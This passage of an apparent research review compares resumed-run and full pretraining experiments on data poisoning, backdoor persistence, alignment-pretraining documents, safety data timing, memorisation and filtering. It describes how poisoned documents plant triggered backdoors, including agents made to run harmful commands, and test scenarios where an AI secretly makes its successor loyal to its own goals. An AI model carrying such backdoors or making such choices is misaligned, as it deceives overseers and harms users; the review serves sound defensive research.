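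Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn which part of the prompt triggers the behaviour. Pythia learned its backdoor from fully poisoned batches, so clean examples in the same window aren't always necessary. But it learned the trigger less precisely, and sometimes switched language after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data soon corrected this, which is consistent with Clarke and colleagues' explanation.

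### After the poisoning stops

Souly and colleagues continued some of the runs from step 71,000 on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, using three mixtures of poisoned and clean data. The backdoor's success rate was close to 100% when clean training began and fell slowly for all three mixtures, but at different speeds. For one mixture, it fell more than for another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The success rate at the end of the window and even its initial decline are therefore poor predictors of how long a backdoor lasts.

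In another test, they trained on five poisoned batches from step 142,000 and then on clean data for the remaining 995 steps of Pythia's schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, much like the invented facts in OLMo. The final model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

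This second test covers the actual end of training, but it is weak evidence about poison that arrives earlier, because the learning rate was near its minimum and the model had few steps left to forget the poison. From step 71,000, a full run would have another 72,000 steps, and the 1,700 clean steps are 2.4% of that. If the decline stayed logarithmic, training from 1,700 to 72,000 clean steps would remove nearly three-quarters as much of the backdoor as training from 10 to 1,700 did. That could leave a weakened backdoor or none.

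The from-scratch runs can't show how much of the poisoning's effect would fade after the poisoned documents stopped, because the training data included them until the end. Full training runs with other kinds of inserted text suggest that much of it would. In *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, recall of repeated passages peaked when the insertions ended and then declined. At the end of training, recall was lower in models given the passages early than in models given them late.

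*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* tracked individual documents inserted into OLMo 2's training data and found that each became sharply more detectable on exposure, then gradually less so. This fading is easy to miss because, at the end of midtraining, documents inserted early were about as detectable as those inserted late. The late documents had less time to fade but were trained on at a lower learning rate, and the two effects cancelled out. A test of persistence therefore needs to measure the same inserted text repeatedly, not just compare early and late insertions at the end.

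Training aimed directly at the behaviour reduced it much faster than clean pretraining did. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia models for 250 steps on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, and the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero.

### How much the agreement is worth

Both kinds of experiment found that success depended on the number of poisoned samples much more than on their share of the data. This supports using resumed runs to study how a simple backdoor responds to dilution. It is not a direct check of the method, because almost everything else differed:

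| | From scratch | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Writing gibberish | Switching to German |
| Models | New models, 600M to 13B | Pythia 6.9B |
| Training data | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Up to 300 steps, after 35,000 to 142,000 steps of the Pile |
| Poison | 100 to 500 documents over a whole run | Often thousands of sequences in a short window |
| Measure of success | Increase in perplexity | Share of prompts on which the language changes |

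The numbers of poisoned samples can't be compared across these columns. Four fully poisoned batches contain 4,096 sequences, about 16 times as many as the 250 documents, but the difference could come from the behaviour being taught, the concentration of poison in each batch, the way success was measured or the resumed run itself. The results agree on the general pattern, but not on how many poisoned samples an attacker would need.

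A short window also makes that pattern more likely, because the backdoor has very little time to fade between exposures. At the lowest poisoning rate in the resumed runs, 0.1%, about 300 poisoned sequences arrived within 300 steps. That is roughly 500 times as concentrated as 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter run, counting both in sequences of Pythia's length. Success over 300 steps might therefore have followed the number of poisoned samples even if billions of tokens of clean text could erase the backdoor. The from-scratch runs rule out such erasure for the gibberish backdoor, which the resumed runs could not have done alone.

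Anthropic left open whether the same pattern would hold for more complex behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with the original study. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that run computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a harmful command. A prompt counted as a success if the agent did so in at least one of 32 attempts.

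With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after all training was 0% at every model size. The behaviour was learnable, since poisoning 0.1% of the training text gave the 4-billion-parameter model a 92.7% success rate with one type of trigger. With another type, 50,000 documents gave 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues found large differences between seeds elsewhere, so the higher rate for the middle model may be noise. Still, 250 documents is clearly not a general threshold for poisoning. The harder behaviour and the extra training before the test could both have raised the number needed.

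Fine-tuning experiments gave similar results. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that backdoor success tracked the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but no backdoor worked with fewer than 750. Bordt and Pawelczyk also repeated a poisoning experiment in a pretraining run that included other experiments.

The pattern may not extend to other effects of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained poisoned and clean models with the same architecture, schedule and number of tokens, and measured how much worse the poisoned ones became at predicting ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

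Δ ≈ C · ε^a

C and a both changed during training and were higher in larger models. Halder and colleagues didn't vary the number of poisoned tokens separately from their share, so they can't show which matters. But a resumed run from a single fork point could misestimate this kind of damage over a whole run, even if it works well for a backdoor.

### What a matched test would need

None of these follow-up studies tested poisoning both from scratch and in a resumed run on the same model. A matched test would use the same documents, behaviour and measure in both experiments, and change only when the documents appear in training. A researcher could do this with Pythia, using the released models as controls. One experiment would train new copies from scratch on the original batches, with poisoned documents spread evenly over all 143,000 steps. The other would resume the original run and insert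 the same documents into short windows. A harmless behaviour such as language switching would be enough. Souly and colleagues withheld code and data that might help attackers, so the researcher would have to build the experiment from the beginning.

The short window has to match the full run's total number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. If 250 documents are spread over 143,000 steps, a 300-step window contains about half a document on average. Putting one document in each of 250 consecutive batches would avoid dense batches, but the poison would still be 572 times as concentrated as in the full run.

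The test should use several doses, including some at which the poisoning only partly succeeds. At a high enough dose, the resumed and from-scratch models would both reach nearly 100% success and appear to agree, even if their thresholds were very different. The researcher should instead compare how many poisoned documents each model needs for a 50% success rate, after deciding how large a difference is acceptable, and should also record the probability of the planted behaviour.

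The resumed runs should start from at least three fork points at the original learning rate. Some should then continue to the end of training on the original data, with regular measurements to show whether the backdoor lasts.

With doses of 50, 100, 250 and 500 documents and three seeds, training from scratch takes 12 full runs. The windows from three fork points total 8,100 steps, less than 6% of one full run. Continuing the three 250-document windows from step 71,000 to the end adds the equivalent of one and a half full runs. The from-scratch models therefore take most of the compute, and starting with a small Pythia would keep the total down. The PolyPythias runs could supply the different seeds if their optimiser states are available. A second model size would be worth adding as soon as the budget allows, because the 600-million-parameter model needed noticeably more poisoned documents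 than the larger ones.

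## Inserting data late or throughout training

The poisoning studies never made that comparison, but several groups have made a similar one with other kinds of data. They trained models of the same design and inserted similar documents either throughout training or only near the end. Their results are the best evidence so far of how much the effect of inserting data late can differ from that of inserting it throughout.

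### Documents about AI behaviour

Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on such text makes a language model behave worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, including post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

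Their test has 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult position and offer it two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers call the second kind of action misaligned, and the score is how often the model picks it. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated thousands of synthetic documents about AIs in similar situations, some showing the AI behaving well and others showing it behaving badly. The remaining questions have no matching documents and test whether the effect carries over.

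They inserted the documents on three schedules:

- Throughout training, the documents made up about 1% of the text, or 5.5 billion tokens in total.
- In midtraining only, a copy of the baseline model trained on about 500 million tokens of the documents. These were the same ones that the models above saw in their own midtraining.
- In a final stretch, the finished baseline model trained on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents.

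The final stretch lasts only about 238 steps, similar in length to the windows in resumed runs. But it is continued pretraining, because the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of midtraining and the researchers raised it to three-quarters of its original peak. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents.

| AI behaviour in the documents | Inserted | Base model | After post-training |
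|---|---|---|---|
| No documents added | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good | Final stretch | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad | Final stretch | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, later insertion always had the larger effect, even though it used less than a tenth as much synthetic text. Recency probably explains some of this, since the final-stretch models were tested right after training on the documents. The high learning rate must have helped too.

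Neither explains the gap between inserting the documents throughout and inserting them in midtraining only. Both groups of models had the same synthetic documents in midtraining, at the same learning rate. The extra five billion tokens earlier in training should have pushed the first group's scores further in the same direction, but they moved less. Tice and colleagues have no good explanation. They also found that the model with bad examples throughout became better behaved early in midtraining, although the share of bad examples in its data had not changed.

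Post-training narrowed most of the differences. Inserting good examples in the final stretch kept 91% of the improvement from inserting them throughout (19.7 of 21.7 points), while inserting them in midtraining kept about half. Tice and colleagues conclude that midtraining captures most of the benefit. That is true with each system prompt they tried, such as one telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but doubtful without a system prompt.

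It's hard to see why inserting the documents in midtraining should work less well than inserting them earlier or later. The difference may be due to chance, because each condition had only one training run. The published error bars cover eight ways of presenting the questions, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

For bad examples, a late experiment would have got the direction of the whole-run effect wrong. After post-training, models given them late in training chose the misaligned action about 10 points more often than the baseline, whereas the model given them throughout chose it 8 points less often. The reversal appeared with every system prompt and on the questions without matching documents.

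Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The result could also be due to chance or to dose, since the models given the documents throughout training saw about eleven times as many of them. Those models were also trained on their ordinary text in a different order from the baseline.

### The same tokens, early or late

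Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, avoided the difference in dose. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for an AI to follow, and had another model add short first-person comments to about 10% of the training documents, judging each document by those values. One model trained on the comments throughout training. Another trained on the same documents without comments, then trained on them again in midtraining with the comments included.

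On this second pass, the loss covered only the comments. Both models therefore learned from the same set of tokens, although the late model processed the documents one extra time. The researchers did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion, then gave all the models the same post-training.

Late comments made the models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) as well as comments throughout training did, or slightly better. But they did not improve the models' choices on a set of moral dilemmas that the training data never targeted. On these, the larger model with comments throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments, and 18 points less often than the one without comments. It was also more likely to put truthfulness and justice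 first, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

In the smaller model, the gap between early and late comments on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. A researcher who tried this on a small model first would probably have concluded that timing hardly mattered. The two models differ in how much text they trained on as well as in size, so it isn't clear which explains the difference in the gap. As in the previous study, each result comes from a single random seed.

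The gain on the dilemmas also disappeared when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers written in the style of the comments. A window could therefore have an effect that stays hidden because later training doesn't elicit it.

Late insertion may have done so much better in the study by Tice and colleagues because their documents describe AIs making much the same choices that the test questions pose. Even the questions without matching documents cover similar risks. In the dilemmas, by contrast, a model has to apply general values to situations that the comments never discuss. Late text may be better at teaching a model what to do in familiar situations than at changing how it decides in new ones.

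Another result from Tice and colleagues fits this explanation. When they replaced the documents in midtraining with stories about kind and loyal AIs in everyday settings, misalignment scores improved much less. But they didn't try the same stories throughout training, so the problem may be the stories themselves.

### Starting partway through

Adding data from the start of training isn't always best. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added safety data from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. Until the safety data was added, the models trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. The safety data included rewritten versions of harmful web pages, examples of refusals, and tags marking harmful text.

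Even within one set of models, the best time to start adding safety data depended on the generation method and the type of attack. With ordinary text generation, models were safest when the safety data began after 20% or 60% of training. With a method that uses the tags to discard continuations that look harmful, it was generally best to start at the beginning, although models with a delayed start resisted optimised jailbreaks better.

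A later start also means less safety data, since the model that started at 60% had it for only 40% of training. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. But the design can't separate the effect of starting late from the effect of training on only safe text first.

Models that started on safety data late may also have learned fewer facts. Accuracy on the quiz dataset TriviaQA was 12.7% with safety data from the beginning, 10.0% with a start at 20% of training, 5.8% with a start at 60%, and 6.0% with no safety data. The rewritten web pages may contain facts that the safe text lacks, but if so, the model that started at 60% should have learned at least some of them from its 240 billion tokens of the mixture. Scores on the other capability tests changed less, so the differences on TriviaQA may be partly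 chance.

### Differences that appear only after more training

Two models can perform equally well at the end of a training window but respond differently to later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models on general web text, then on music data, then on instructions. For some models, they also included a little of the music data in the first stage. After the second stage, models with and without this early exposure could perform similarly on music, but after the third, those with it had often retained much more of what they had learned.

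*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends mixing specialised data into pretraining as early as possible. A model pretrained without this data has to be larger to reach the same performance in the specialised field after fine-tuning.

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism in tiny two-layer networks. The networks learned to copy either the first or the last item in a string, depending on the preceding examples. Some were trained equally on both tasks from the start, while others began with 90% of one task and moved gradually to an equal mix.

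The researchers then trained each network to refuse one of the tasks. Networks trained equally on both tasks often began refusing the other task too, even though the comparison included only networks that had mastered both. Those with the uneven start did this much less. They used partly separate circuits for the two tasks, so the new training could change one without disturbing the other. Results from networks this small may not carry over to language models, but the experiment shows that the order of data can matter even when test scores look the same.

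Researchers disagree about how well the effects of late alignment data survive post-training. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, trained three finished Qwen3 base models on about 200 million tokens of combined safety and general reasoning data. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 25–34% to 5–8%, and most of this improvement survived fine-tuning on purely general data. Some of the initial drop may have come from learning to answer in a chat format, since the smallest model's score on general tasks also nearly doubled.

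Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, found much weaker protection in models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a task in which the model chooses a ship for a trading voyage and can either maximise profit or follow a charter of rules. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of general text and text about the charter, then fine-tuned it on examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it.

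The charter also had two rules that never came up in fine-tuning. The model followed these 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the charter. So the model learned something from the late documents beyond what was in the fine-tuning examples, but it didn't follow the two rules reliably.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training.

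None of these three studies includes a model trained with the same data throughout pretraining, so they can't show whether starting earlier would have made the effects last longer. Minder and colleagues had such models and tested this by training their finished models on chemistry text. Resistance to direct harmful requests collapsed in all of them, regardless of when the comments were introduced. The models trained with comments throughout also got worse on the dilemmas but still did better than the others. Mixing in 5% safety examples restored most of what every model had lost.

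### How quickly models forget test questions

Benchmark contamination happens when test questions end up in the training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) deliberately inserted questions from seven tests between 4 and 144 times each and left out 10,000 other questions. They measured the effect as the difference between the same model's accuracy on the inserted questions and on the omitted ones, so no control run is needed.

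They counted training in multiples of 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling. A 124-million-parameter model saw the questions between the first and second multiples. One multiple later, it still did better on them at every level of repetition. After five multiples, the difference had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times. Bordt and Pawelczyk later found heavy forgetting in larger models too, but 144 repetitions still had a measurable effect after five multiples.

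Forgetting also depends on the later text being new. When Bordt and colleagues trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained. Continuing a run on a small, repeated dataset could therefore make a window's effect look more permanent than it would be in ordinary pretraining.

In other models, the repetitions came at random points throughout training, so by chance some questions appeared mostly early and others mostly late. The models retained the early questions least, as expected, but they retained evenly spread questions even better than late ones. A late window can therefore understate the whole-run effect even with the same number of repetitions. The equal-dose calculation in the one-weight illustration always overstated that effect, but it didn't include any benefit from spacing.

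Bordt and colleagues also inserted questions from four tests partway through OLMo's training, showing each question four times. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued training on ordinary data for 25,000 steps, 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two of the tests, the model was no longer measurably better than the original. When the researchers stretched the 1-billion-parameter model's forgetting curve by 5.9, the ratio of the two model sizes, it closely matched the larger model's, so the larger model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same amount.

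In both the OLMo runs and the small models trained from scratch, the gain is large at first and mostly temporary. The results don't give a common rate of forgetting because the models, questions and number of repetitions differ.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay. In the notation of the AdamW update given earlier, the share of an update at step s that remains at step T is

(1 − η(s+1)λ) · (1 − η(s+2)λ) · … · (1 − η(T)λ)

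Bordt and colleagues treat this measure as an upper limit on what survives, because models in their experiments forgot faster than it predicts. By this measure, updates from the first 40% of OLMo 7B's training had almost vanished by the end. Early text can still have a lasting influence by affecting later updates.

The formula is less useful for Pythia. With λ = 0.1 and the learning-rate schedule given earlier for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, weight decay would leave about 80% of an update from step 71,000 in place at the end of training, but later gradient updates could still erase most of its effect.

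### Filtering out text

Removing data late is a different problem because the model has already been trained on the earlier text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered out biology text that could be used to cause harm. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models were trained on 500 billion tokens, then on a final 50 billion with more scientific and instructional material. Tice and colleagues later started from the unfiltered model in their own work.

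The strict filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the first stage. The lenient filter sent those documents to a classifier, which kept many of them. O'Brien and colleagues tried every combination of the two filters. The biology column shows the average score on two multiple-choice tests, where a lower score means the filter worked better.

| First stage | Final stage | Biology | General knowledge |
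|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Lenient | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Lenient | Lenient | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Lenient | Strict | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The four filtered models score within about one point of each other on biology, so the choice of filter made little difference in either stage. The table can't show whether filtering only one stage would have been enough, because every filtered model used a filter in both.

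Filling this gap would take fairly little compute. O'Brien and colleagues released the training data and the model checkpoints from before the final stage. A researcher could give the unfiltered model a filtered final stage, then give a filtered model an unfiltered one. Each experiment would need only a tenth as many tokens as the first stage. The result isn't obvious. Filtering only the final stage would leave 500 billion tokens of earlier learning in place, but that stage also has a lot of scientific text for its length.

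There is some evidence that adding text late in training is a poor substitute for filtering out unwanted text throughout. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately false biology documents into the final stage, hoping to further suppress the model's biology knowledge, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

Restoring the missing knowledge late was also difficult. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text similar to what they had filtered out. This restored less of the knowledge than the same fine-tuning did in unfiltered models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't change the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid the safeguards in the unfiltered models.

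Tice and colleagues also tried filtering, removing text about AI from both stages. This reduced misaligned choices in the base model from 44.7% to 30.9%, a much smaller change than adding good examples made. After post-training, the difference was only 4 points. They didn't filter the stages separately either.

### Where late and whole-run results agree

For data that researchers add, the comparisons differ by behaviour:

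| Added data and behaviour | Direction of the late effect | Size compared with the whole run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI examples, similar choices | Same | Larger in base models; about half to nearly equal after post-training | Tice and colleagues |
| Bad AI examples, similar choices | Same in base models; opposite after post-training | Larger in base models; no useful estimate after post-training | Tice and colleagues |
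| Value comments, resisting jailbreaks | Same | Equal or slightly larger | Minder and colleagues |
| Value comments, new moral dilemmas | No benefit from late data | Missed | Minder and colleagues |
| Repeated test questions, recall | Same | Smaller than with even spacing | Bordt and colleagues |

Inserting data late most often changes results in the same direction as inserting it throughout training when the test closely resembles the inserted text. It matches the size of the effect less reliably. When doses were equal, only the effect on jailbreak resistance was similar in size. The effect of good AI examples was also close, but that result came from a single run with a much smaller dose and a high learning rate. Neither result is enough to justify estimating the whole-run effect by multiplying the late-insertion effect by a standard factor.

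The reversal for bad examples appeared only after post-training, and the full difference in how well models remembered the music data appeared only after instruction training. A resumed-run experiment about how a finished assistant will behave should therefore apply the same post-training to both the changed model and its control before comparing them. This adds compute, but far less than a second pretraining run would.

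None of these studies compares removing data only late in training with removing it throughout, so it is still unknown how much of the effect of removing it throughout would be missed by removing it only late.

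## Other ways to run a pretraining experiment cheaply

A resumed run changes the data for only part of training and usually measures the effect soon afterwards. Four other designs avoid at least some of its weaknesses without requiring a full-size training run for every question. They have their own weaknesses, so they work best as a check on a resumed run or as a replacement where resuming can't answer the question.

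| Design | Main cost | What it estimates | Weakness of resuming it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many experiments in one full run | One full run, shared | Whole-run effect of small, unrelated changes | Late start and short window |
| Comparing training text with held-out text at released checkpoints | Scoring text, with no training | How much the original model memorised | Restart errors and drift |
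| Small models trained in full | Full runs at a small size | Whole-run effect in a smaller model | Late start and short window |
| Branches that end in a learning-rate decay | Roughly 1% to 20% of a full run each | Effect of late data on a finished model | Testing a model partway through its schedule |

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2 1B, the smallest OLMo 2 model at 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. They ran ten experiments in that single run by changing a total of 1.8% of the tokens. They spread most of the changes evenly over training, so the finished model shows the effects of making those changes throughout training. The run took 15 days on eight H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 288 per experiment.

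The control took much less compute to train. Its first 90,000 steps used the same starting weights, batches and learning rate as the original model, so they could start from the developer's checkpoint at that step instead of repeating the training. They then trained both models for another 10,000 steps while lowering the learning rate to zero. The experiments hardly affected general performance, with the changed model scoring 55.2% on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions and the control scoring 55.5%.

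Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies of contamination, poisoning, memorisation and forgetting, and reached the same broad conclusions. Another tested how much text a model needs to learn an invented fact, using four of the fictional passages from Chang and colleagues. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability of the right answers and adjusted how many paraphrases of the passages to add next. The finished model answered 25% of the questions correctly after training on 26 million tokens about the four passages, or 0.012% of its data. That total includes the tokens needed to relearn what the model had forgotten, which a short training window would leave out.

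The maths experiment allows a rare comparison between a short resumed run and a full run. In the full run, 180 million tokens of synthetic maths problems raised accuracy on the easiest problems from 39.2% to 99.6%. In a separate resumed run of 100 steps, about 2.1 million tokens raised it by 45.4 points, which is three-quarters of the full run's gain from about 1% of the text. This comparison makes the resumed run look more efficient than it was, because accuracy in the full run had almost reached the maximum and could rise little further. It also doesn't show how much of the resumed run's gain would have survived further training.

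### Do the experiments interfere with each other?

Sharing a run works only if one experiment doesn't change the result of another. Let Yᵢ(S) be the result of experiment i when the training data include the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every i and every set T of other experiments,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

With ten experiments there are 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train in full. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore look for interference with short resumed runs before the full run begins. They load the original OLMo 2 model at step 100,000 with its optimiser state and train for 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the tokens with data from experiment j. They then measure the results of all the experiments:

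D(j, i) = Yᵢ({j}) − Yᵢ(∅)

D measures the experiment's own effect when i and j are the same, and interference when they differ. One more run combines the data from all the experiments. The whole test takes about 1,100 steps, or about 1% of the full run.

To decide whether a result was significant, the researchers compared it with the changes in each score over 2,000 steps of ordinary training. Estimating noise this way takes little compute, but the measurements come from one continuous run, so they aren't independent. They also don't include the disturbance that an irrelevant edit would cause.

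As expected, the test showed that training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, interfered with results on the related ARC-Challenge, raising accuracy by 6.2 points. The test found no significant interference among the experiments in the shared run. Results were similar at a later checkpoint, and the test found no interference in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models either.

The evidence that these short runs predict interference over a full run is only indirect. It comes mainly from the five successful replications, since strong interference would probably have spoiled at least one of them. But Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to reproduce the earlier studies' conclusions, not their exact figures, so they could have missed moderate interference. They did not check the prediction directly by training full runs with one experiment alone, or with two that the test had found to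 interfere.

The test doesn't work for one memorisation experiment, which removes certain sequences from the whole of training. The model at step 100,000 has already seen those sequences, so leaving them out for another 100 steps makes no significant difference. The test could also miss interference that builds up slowly.

This design suits small changes with narrow effects, since a broader change, such as a new filter for the whole dataset, would affect every other experiment in the run. Even if the experiments are independent, a single run at each model size gives no direct estimate of how much the results would vary with another random seed.

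### How much text to change

Bordt and Pawelczyk also varied the dose in their 100-step runs, which makes their results useful for planning other resumed runs:

| Share of tokens changed | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | About 2,100 | Generally no measurable effect |
| 0.1% | About 210,000 | Clear effects, including a 20-point gain on the easiest maths problems |
| 1% | About 2.1 million | Stronger effects, including the 45.4-point gain |
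| 5% | About 10.5 million | Slightly higher loss on ordinary text |

They warn that large, sudden changes to the data can make training unstable, because a run resumed with its old optimiser state has no warm-up. In the maths results, ten times as much text produced only a little more than twice the gain, so it isn't safe to assume that effects grow in proportion to the amount of data.

Over a full run of 210 billion tokens, though, even 0.001% is 2.1 million tokens, the same number as in 1% of a 100-step window. The smallest detectable dose also depends on what the test measures, since an exact copy of an inserted sentence should be easier to detect than a change in a broad behaviour.

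### Measuring memorisation without training

The released data order also lets researchers study the original run without restarting it. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci and colleagues measured how much training on a piece of text improves Pythia models' predictions of it. A model may have a low loss on a text simply because the text is easy to predict, so the researchers had to estimate how well the model would have predicted it without training on it.

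They used difference-in-differences, a method from economics. It takes the model's improvement on a batch and subtracts its improvement on held-out text over the same period. Let Y(c, g) be the average log probability, at checkpoint c, of the sequences the model trained on at step g. Let Y(c, ∞) be the average for sequences it never trained on. The memorisation estimate is

M(g, c) = [Y(c, g) − Y(g−1, g)] − [Y(c, ∞) − Y(g−1, ∞)]

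Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Text | Just before step g | At checkpoint c | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch g | −5,000 | −4,880 | 120 |
| Held-out text | −5,050 | −4,960 | 90 |

The estimate is 120 − 90 = 30. Comparing the two kinds of text only at checkpoint c would give 80, but 50 of that difference existed before the model trained on the batch.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without training on the batch, the model would on average have improved on it as much as on the held-out text. Randomly shuffling the data makes this plausible. The second, no anticipation, is that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. Repeated text can produce misleading patterns, so Lesci and colleagues used models trained on the deduplicated Pile and focused on the first pass through it.

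They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints, about 3.2 billion tokens for each model. Scoring text takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it, so this takes about as much compute as 510 steps of Pythia's training. The method uses only the published weights, so a missing optimiser state or a badly restored learning rate can't affect the result. It also works at intermediate checkpoints, whereas influence functions assume that training has converged.

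Memorisation measured soon after training on a batch was strongest for batches early in the run, when the learning rate was high. By the end of the first pass, memorisation was strongest for the most recent batches. On average, it stopped declining about 25,000 steps after the model trained on the text. Chang and colleagues extended forgetting curves to zero for OLMo, and this plateau is a reason to be careful about doing so, although the models and texts differ. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the pattern in the 410-million-parameter model was similar enough to predict the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model.

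Lesci and colleagues had to group all the batches between two checkpoints, so their first measurement comes up to 1,000 steps after the model trained on the text. That can be too late to capture the early peak Chang and colleagues saw with invented facts. The estimate is also an average over many sequences, and it measures only how well the model predicts the text it trained on. It can't show how a document affects gender bias, for example, or what a model would learn from a document that wasn't in its data.

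A resumed run could check the parallel-trends assumption directly. The researcher would replace a batch with other text, train to the next checkpoint and score the model on the original batch. This measures how the model performs on that batch without training on it, which difference-in-differences has to estimate.

### Training small models in full

A researcher can also train a small model on the changed data from start to finish. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training Pythia's 160-million-parameter model on all 300 billion tokens would take about 2.3% as much compute as training the 6.9-billion-parameter one. That is roughly 780 GPU-hours if both models use the chips equally efficiently. Ten resumed runs of the larger model, each lasting 300 steps, take about 700 GPU-hours. The small model therefore lets a researcher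 study a whole training run with a similar amount of compute, but not at the size of interest.

In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well results from small models predict which data will suit a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets, using 100 tokens per parameter. Results from the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better of two datasets for the largest models in about 80% of pairs. Each of these small runs took about 2% as much compute as a large one. The predictions were wrong for about 60 of the 300 possible pairs, compared with about 150 for random guessing.

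Ranking datasets at one small model size can't predict when one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues saw such crossovers often, though some may have been noise, because benchmark scores for some datasets varied by as much as 2 points between random seeds. Fitting a curve to results from several sizes could in principle predict crossovers, but none of the eight curve-fitting methods they tried was better than single-size ranking at identifying the better dataset for the same compute.

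On two coding tests, small models were too weak for their accuracy to show much about which dataset was better. When the researchers instead used the probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer, they correctly predicted the better dataset for large models about 80% of the time.

The learning rate can also change which dataset looks best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings of 23 datasets from small models with those from larger models, whose settings were tuned separately for each dataset, as a developer would do. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at standard learning rates, and above 0.92 when they were trained at rates below 10⁻⁴.

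They explain this with a single step of gradient descent. If g is the gradient on the training text, a step at learning rate η changes the validation loss by approximately

−η · ∇ℓ(val)ᵀg + ½η² · gᵀHg

The first term measures whether the training text pushes the model in a useful direction. The second depends on the curvature H and grows with the square of the learning rate, so at higher rates it can reverse the ranking of two datasets. The first term dominates at a very low rate, so Wang and colleagues recommend using one to rank datasets. It would be the wrong choice for most resumed runs, which are meant to show what a particular model would have learned at its own rate.

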